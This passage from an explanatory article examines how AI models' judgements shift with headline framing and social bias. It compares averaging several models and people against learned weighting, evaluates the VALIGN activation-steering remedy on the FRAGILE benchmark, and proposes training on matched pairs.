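$$G_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} G_j$$

Averaging the four models' scores in the Chinese headline study would leave a gap of 1.20 points between emotional and positive headlines, larger than the steadiest model's gap of 1.05.

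Abels and Lenaerts found the same problem with social bias. They asked models and people to rate how likely headlines were to be real. Half of the headlines were genuine, and half had the groups swapped, so that "Men more likely than women to say they are financially better off" became a claim about women. Individual models were more accurate than individual people (61% against 55%), but the models' errors were much more alike. On a measure where 1 means that two judges are right and wrong on the same headlines and 0 means no relation, pairs of models averaged 0.86 and pairs of people 0.39.

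The table shows results for groups of eight judges. Bias is how much more the group believed genuine headlines with good news about white people than those with good news about Black people, on a scale where 1 is complete belief. The right-hand columns show results when a program learned how much weight to give each judge on each topic (age, ethnicity or gender).

| Group | Simple average: accuracy | Simple average: bias | Learned weights: accuracy | Learned weights: bias |
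|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 65.2% | 0.24 | 70.1% | 0.14 |
| People | 61.1% | 0.17 | 74.9% | 0.08 |
| Mixed | 64.1% | 0.21 | 77.7% | 0.05 |
| Mixed, with the strongest models | 67.8% | 0.23 | 81.3% | 0.04 |

A simple average can therefore be more biased than some of the models in it. Claude 3 Opus alone had a bias of 0.06, compared with 0.24 for the group average. On altered headlines about gender, only a minority of models had a statistically significant bias, but the group average did, because averaging reduced the noise without reducing the bias the models shared.

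Adding people to groups of models helped much less than the study's summary suggests unless the program also learned how much weight to give each member. With a simple average, mixed groups were nearly as biased as groups of models. People were biased in the same direction as the models, so averaging cancelled little of the bias. With learned weights, mixed groups were the most accurate and had no significant biases.

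Learning those weights requires headlines with known answers. These are easy to get when the question is whether a headline is genuine, but severity scores have no known correct values. A user could instead learn the weights from matched pairs, giving more weight to judges with small gaps between paired scores, as long as those judges can still tell serious events from minor ones. The human judges also cost far more than extra calls to a model.

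The study measured framing separately, by checking whether a judge's belief in a headline and in its swapped version added up to 1. Models did better than people on this, and six of the 18, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showed no framing effect. The table shows reductions in social bias, so it is only indirect evidence that mixed groups would reduce a framing gap. The University of Zurich also suggested checking a score with a second model, but all four models in that study marked down Chinese authors, so a second model might well have made the same mistake as the first.

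### Changing the model itself

The remaining option is to make the model less sensitive to framing in the first place. In *Framing Matters* (May 2026), Hwang and colleagues also propose a remedy, VALIGN, and test it on FRAGILE, their benchmark of 24,070 decisions. The framings in FRAGILE include stressing a particular value (value-tinted framing), making an option more vivid, and describing an option's consequences as immediate or distant (temporal framing).

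The temporal frames changed 23 to 38% of decisions, depending on the model, compared with 16 to 23% for plain paraphrases. Some temporal frames also seem to change the facts. One rewrite turns a plan to fund a community's "immediate needs" into a plan to fund its "enduring needs", which could describe a different budget. The model that checked the rewrites gave this one the top score. On triage questions, where the right decision often depends on urgency, temporal frames changed 55 to 79% of decisions, and some of those changes may have been reasonable.

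VALIGN adjusts the model's activations while it reads a prompt, without retraining the model. To prepare, the researchers ask the model what values guide its decisions and record its activations about two thirds of the way through the network. This gives a "value direction", $\hat{w}$. They also record how the activations change when they add a temporal or vivid frame, and extract the four main directions of change, $\hat{v}_1$ to $\hat{v}_4$.

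When the model later makes a decision, a standing instruction tells it to step back from urgency, vividness and emotional pull and let its core values guide it. The software then changes the activations $h$ in two steps:

$$h^* = h + \alpha\hat{w}, \qquad h' = h^* - \sum_{i=1}^{4}(h^* \cdot \hat{v}_i)\,\hat{v}_i$$

The first step pushes the activations towards the value direction, with $\alpha$ setting the strength. The second step removes their components along the four framing directions. In two dimensions, if the framing direction were the horizontal axis, the point (3, 5) would become (0, 5).

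This table shows the share of decisions that changed under framing. The middle columns show results for two prompts used without changing the activations. One prompt asks for an objective evaluation, and the other tells the model to rely on its values.

| Model | No remedy | "Be objective" prompt | Values prompt | Full VALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 50.7% | 20.8% | 13.2% |
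| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 52.3% | 21.0% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 53.1% | 22.0% | 21.1% |

VALIGN reduced the changes in all three models and for all three kinds of framing. The 28.6% that Hwang and colleagues give as their overall average is actually the figure for Llama, which benefited most. In Qwen, the values prompt produced nearly all of the improvement by itself. The instruction had to be in the system prompt. At the start or end of the user's prompt, it did little for Llama and made Mistral slightly worse.

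Hwang and colleagues conclude that ordinary prompts make framing effects worse, but the figures for the "be objective" prompt look odd. With two options, a model answering at random would change its decision about 50% of the time, so the prompt may have disrupted the answers in general. Qwen changed its decision even more often with step-by-step reasoning, at 58.3%, but the researchers limited the reasoning to 150 tokens, which could have cut it off before the model reached a decision. Neither result is good evidence about what a modern reasoning model would do.

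More consistent decisions were not always more accurate. On triage questions, VALIGN raised accuracy by 0.2 to 8.2 percentage points compared with the framed prompts alone. On conflicts between duties, it raised Qwen's accuracy by up to 16.5 points but lowered Llama's by 5 to 14, and it lowered Mistral's by 19 points under value-tinted framing. A model that relies on its own values may ignore an instruction in the question to put a particular duty first.

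Prompts can have similar side effects. In *CogBias*, debiasing instructions raised accuracy on framing questions from 17.7% to 24.3%, averaged over three models. But accuracy on questions about hyperbolic discounting, the habit of overvaluing immediate rewards, fell from 42.8% to 21.8%. A user who adopts a remedy for framing should therefore check the model's other judgements.

VALIGN also requires access to a model's activations, so it can't be used on models that companies offer only through an online service. Its results on Llama 3.1 70B are hard to interpret. The share of changed decisions fell from 86.1% to 38.2%, but the starting rate was far above chance and three times that of the 8B version, which suggests that something other than ordinary framing was affecting the decisions.

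Training a model on matched pairs would be a more direct approach. For each pair, the training could penalise both errors and inconsistency:

$$\text{loss} = \text{error against reference scores} + \lambda\,[s(A) - s(B)]^2$$

A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on giving both versions the same score. The error term keeps the model from giving every event the same score. Both versions in a pair would have to state the same facts, or the training would teach the model to ignore real differences between events. Developers already use a related technique against social bias, adding training examples with the demographic groups swapped. For severity scores, someone would first have to write a large set of matched headlines and collect reference scores from people who had read only neutral accounts of the events.
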